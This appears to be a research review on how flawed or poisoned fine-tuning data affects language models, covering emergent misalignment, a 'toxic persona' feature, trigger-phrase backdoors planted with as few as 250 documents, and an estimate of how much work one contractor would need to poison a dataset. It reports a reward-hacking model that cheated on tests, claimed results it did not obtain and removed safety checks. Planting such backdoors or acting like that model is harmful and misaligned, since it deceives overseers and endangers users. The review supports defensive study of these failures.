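A demonstration with a wrong final answer can still contain useful reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter model write solutions to problems, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and trained smaller models on each group. On school-level word problems, a two-billion-parameter model reached 29% accuracy after training on human solutions, 38% after training on the larger model's correct solutions, and 40% after training on its incorrect ones.

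Much of this advantage probably comes from style. Even before fine-tuning, the small model predicted the larger model's wording better than human wording. On a harder set of competition problems, having the larger model paraphrase the human solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 20% without changing the mathematics. Comparing human with machine solutions therefore mixes the effect of correctness with the effect of familiar wording.

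Comparing right and wrong solutions from the same model avoids that problem, and the result depends on the task. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach an exact target, the small model reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on incorrect ones. One wrong operation ruins a Countdown solution, but a solution to a word problem can have several sound steps before an error in the last line. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten with right answers, four had fundamentally flawed reasoning.

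They also asked the larger model for solutions that were bad throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. The small model's best scores on the competition problems were:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues describe the model as tolerant of moderate error because it scored 18% when a quarter of its training solutions were flawed, about the same as when it was trained on human solutions. But it scored 23% when all the solutions were correct and came from the same source as the flawed ones. When all the solutions were flawed, it scored below the 12% it had achieved without any fine-tuning.

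An expert's slip in the last step of a calculation probably does little damage to a model trained on it. A wrong assumption near the start is worse, because every later step then demonstrates how to reason from a false premise. In 2024 experiments cited by Chandra and colleagues, Havrilla and Iyer found that models withstood large amounts of isolated miscalculation but were highly sensitive to small amounts of error that spoiled all the later steps.

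### When half the answers are wrong

Those tests used models of at most nine billion parameters and problems whose answers a program can check. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested professional subjects and a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time, they fine-tuned it on 6,000 demonstrations from one field (coding, finance, health or law), of which between 10% and 90% were correct. A language model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 100 questions in the same field.

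In finance, health and law, quality rose sharply as the share of correct data went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. Coding improved more gradually. Ouyang and colleagues put the turning point at about 50% correct data, below which the models became unreliable. Most of the audits of expert-written material found error rates far below 50%.

The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts of error. Its results section describes the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant, but its abstract describes the damage as dramatic. The experiment couldn't settle the question because it had no model fine-tuned only on correct answers. The point marked 100% on the charts is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so if a model trained on 90% correct data does worse, the cause could be the wrong 10% or the fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors also work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies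 AI training data and benefits if developers think quality is worth paying for.

### From bad advice to broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the same effect in other fields. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, for example telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were less conspicuous.

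The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave it 44 unrelated prompts. One prompt asked for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model suggested freelance work, while a copy trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers also read samples from every model they called misaligned.

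Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones, which is a concern for anyone who relies on reviewers to remove the worst material. Part of the difference may come from the grading. Models trained on obviously wrong answers more often replied with absurd jokes, which counted as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new samples.

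#### A character inside the model

To find out why the damage spread, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into components, here 2.1 million, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers call these components features and interpret each one by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

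One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, that model also gave misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. These interventions are better evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment than the correlation alone would be.

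Their explanation is that a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of speaker in ordinary text, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers then makes such a speaker more prominent, because this raises the probability of all the bad answers at once. The speaker's other habits also become more likely. In separate experiments that fit this account, some reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

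#### How much bad data it took

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while the code data required 75%. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier data-poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

The toxic persona feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the answers (300 of 6,000) were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who tracked the feature during training might therefore get a warning before the model misbehaved in any test. The rise would show that something in the dataset was pushing the model in a bad direction, but not which answers were responsible.

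This was an easy case for monitoring. The researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models before and after brief training on one subject. The most relevant features were still among the 100 with the largest increases when the researchers measured activity on the training data alone, but someone would have had to recognise what those features meant. A feature for malicious characters may well not activate if the only fault in the data is a sincere mistake about depreciation.

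Ouyang and colleagues found less misalignment with the same model and the same number of demonstrations. In finance, health and law they saw noticeable effects only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and in code they saw none at any proportion they tested. They used different examples and judged the answers differently, so the 25% threshold is a result from one experiment on health advice.

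### Do honest human errors have the same effect?

All the wrong advice in the main experiments came from GPT-4o, which was asked to write it. Thousands of answers produced that way may share a tone or pattern that honest mistakes lack.

Wang and colleagues checked this with human-written material, including 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software and 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. Some of the resulting models produced answers that the grader labeled misaligned, but they also produced a lot of garbled text. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was barely active in these models, and harmless human-written datasets caused nearly as much trouble as faulty ones.

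The researchers suspect that the garbling comes from training a model on text unlike its own. When they had GPT-4o slightly reword the human answers, both the incoherence and the misalignment fell. They don't rule out that human-written data could cause true emergent misalignment, especially if the data were more clearly malicious.

This is the part of the study most relevant to expert demonstrations, and it is reassuring about careless errors because thousands of real programming flaws did not turn GPT-4o into a generally harmful model. The study did not include dangerous advice deliberately written by hand by a doctor, which falls somewhere between the two kinds of data.

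Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, seems to affect the results. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Even before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers were misaligned, including unprompted suggestions of suicide. Fine-tuning on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate, mostly by increasing the kinds of misaligned answers the model already gave. A developer could mistake this increase for the effect of bad demonstrations.

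#### Wrong rewards

Wang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, for which experts supply rubrics and reference answers. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. Emergent misalignment appeared in many of these cases, although the model received only a score and no bad examples written by others. However, the grader always favoured wrong answers, unlike a set of rubrics with a few mistakes.

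A reward that is merely easy to cheat had a narrower effect. Another version of o3-mini learned to exploit weak software tests, and by the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. It scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it more often claimed results it could not have obtained and more often removed safety checks when that helped with its task. Tests that accept bad work could therefore teach a model other bad behavior besides the solutions they wrongly accept, and audits of failed tasks tend to miss such tests.

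### Backdoors need only a few examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in models' pretraining text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. In models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 planted documents were enough to create this backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the backdoor still worked in them even though the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

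The clean data does little to counteract a backdoor because it does not contain the trigger phrase, so the model learns nearly everything about that phrase from the planted examples. Similarly, when a false rule appears in every demonstration on its topic, there are no correct demonstrations to counteract it.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one test, Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever an English question contained the trigger. It took between 50 and 90 examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 items. In the largest dataset, 90 examples are less than 0.1% of the total. They fitted this curve to the success rate for k planted examples in a dataset of n items:

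success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ).

On the curve, increasing the dataset size n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number needed for 80% success only from about 32 to about 37. Both figures are lower than the 50 to 90 in the experiment, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well, so the curve is useful mainly for showing how little dataset size matters.

Wan and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that 100 poisoned examples could make a smaller model treat a chosen phrase as negative. False information may also cause errors without a trigger phrase. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. Text that makes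 up a tiny share of a corpus can still be a large share of its material on one medical topic.

A reviewer could easily recognise the planted examples used by Souly and colleagues, which were gibberish, German answers to English questions, or harmful instructions following a strange phrase. The experiments show how few examples are needed to plant a backdoor, but they did not test whether those examples would get past a reviewer. The researchers note that outsiders could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, and say that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of attacks through the public web. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more examples. A backdoor that produces subtly wrong professional answers would be more complicated than one that switches language, so it might need more.

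### What one contractor could supply

If a demonstration takes three hours, a little more than the average for Mercor's professional tasks, the quantities in the experiments convert to working time as follows.

| Result | Examples | Hours | Full-time work at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild emergent misalignment, code (75% of 6,000) | 4,500 | 13,500 | 6½ years |
| Mild emergent misalignment, health (25% of 6,000) | 1,500 | 4,500 | just over 2 years |
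| Toxic persona feature responds (5% of 6,000) | 300 | 900 | 5 months |
| Gibberish backdoor in first-stage training | 250 | 750 | 4 to 5 months |
| German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | 150 to 270 | 4 to 7 weeks |

Someone working 20 hours a week on a six-week project would write about 40 demonstrations, fewer than any row of the table requires. Reaching 1,500 would take about 38 such people submitting only wrong answers, and each extra faulty demonstration gives reviewers another chance to notice. A single contractor working by hand therefore seems unable to cause emergent misalignment through a mixed dataset. A backdoor looks possible for someone who stays on a project for a few months, provided reviewers let the examples through.

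The estimate of total hours depends on the assumption that each demonstration takes three hours. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in OpenAI's study, and a contractor who also uses a chatbot can work much faster. A company could remove much of that advantage by limiting how many tasks each person may submit.

Counting examples this way also leaves out the most ordinary danger, which is that one expert sincerely repeats the same mistake. The only expert contributing on a rare disease might write all 20 demonstrations about it in 60 hours and get the same thing wrong in each. None of these experiments measured how many such demonstrations it would take to overturn what a large model had already learned about that disease. The number might be small if the model's earlier training data contained little on the subject.

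### What later training removes

Models usually receive further training after they learn from demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted worked solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a one-billion-parameter model on them. In one problem, two-thirds of the students in a class have brown eyes, half of those also have black hair, and six students have both. The task is to find the size of the class. The correct working is 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. A corrupted version started from eight students instead of six and carried the mistake through to an answer of 24.

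The experiments covered 361 versions of the training set, varying the type of error, its position and the share of corrupted solutions. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, compared with 43.6% for clean data. The model then went through reinforcement learning on thousands of problems, with rewards for correct final answers, and accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of how much of the earlier data had been corrupted. In the worst case, bad demonstrations had removed almost all of the model's ability, but it still finished within two percentage points of the model that had started with clean ones.

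The demonstrations seem to have taught the model mainly how to lay out a solution. After reinforcement learning, a model first trained on only eight three-line sums, all of them wrong, reached 69%. A model first trained on the full set of correct solutions reached 61%, and one given no demonstrations reached 35%.

The recovery was possible because Misra and colleagues had a reliable reference answer for every problem, so reinforcement learning could reward correct answers. If experts had made the same mistake in the demonstrations and the reference answers, reinforcement learning would have rewarded the mistake. In medicine and law, a developer would often have to rely instead on rubrics from the same small group of specialists.

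Correct demonstrations can also undo some of the harm. Wang and colleagues retrained the copy of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, which they count as 120 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Retraining on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who tested only for broad misalignment could think the model was repaired when it still had the original fault. On a wider set of tests, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal even after 180 steps.

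Backdoors can fade in the same way. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, then cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% by training the model on 100 examples of German questions answered in English. They knew which behaviour to correct, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not. In another experiment, a long run of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated the backdoor. They contrast this with 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived standard later training, particularly in larger models.

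A commercial developer can't treat either 1,500 or 250 as a safety limit. The 1,500 wrong health answers were a quarter of a dataset on a single subject. If a developer mixed the same 6,000 demonstrations with 50,000 on other subjects, the wrong answers would make up less than 3%, and the effect might or might not survive. The 250 documents were used in an earlier stage of training and taught a model to produce nonsense. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are also much less advanced than the models developers train now. A larger model may learn a false pattern from fewer examples, or its existing knowledge may be harder to override.

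Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training, when little training remains to correct a mistake.
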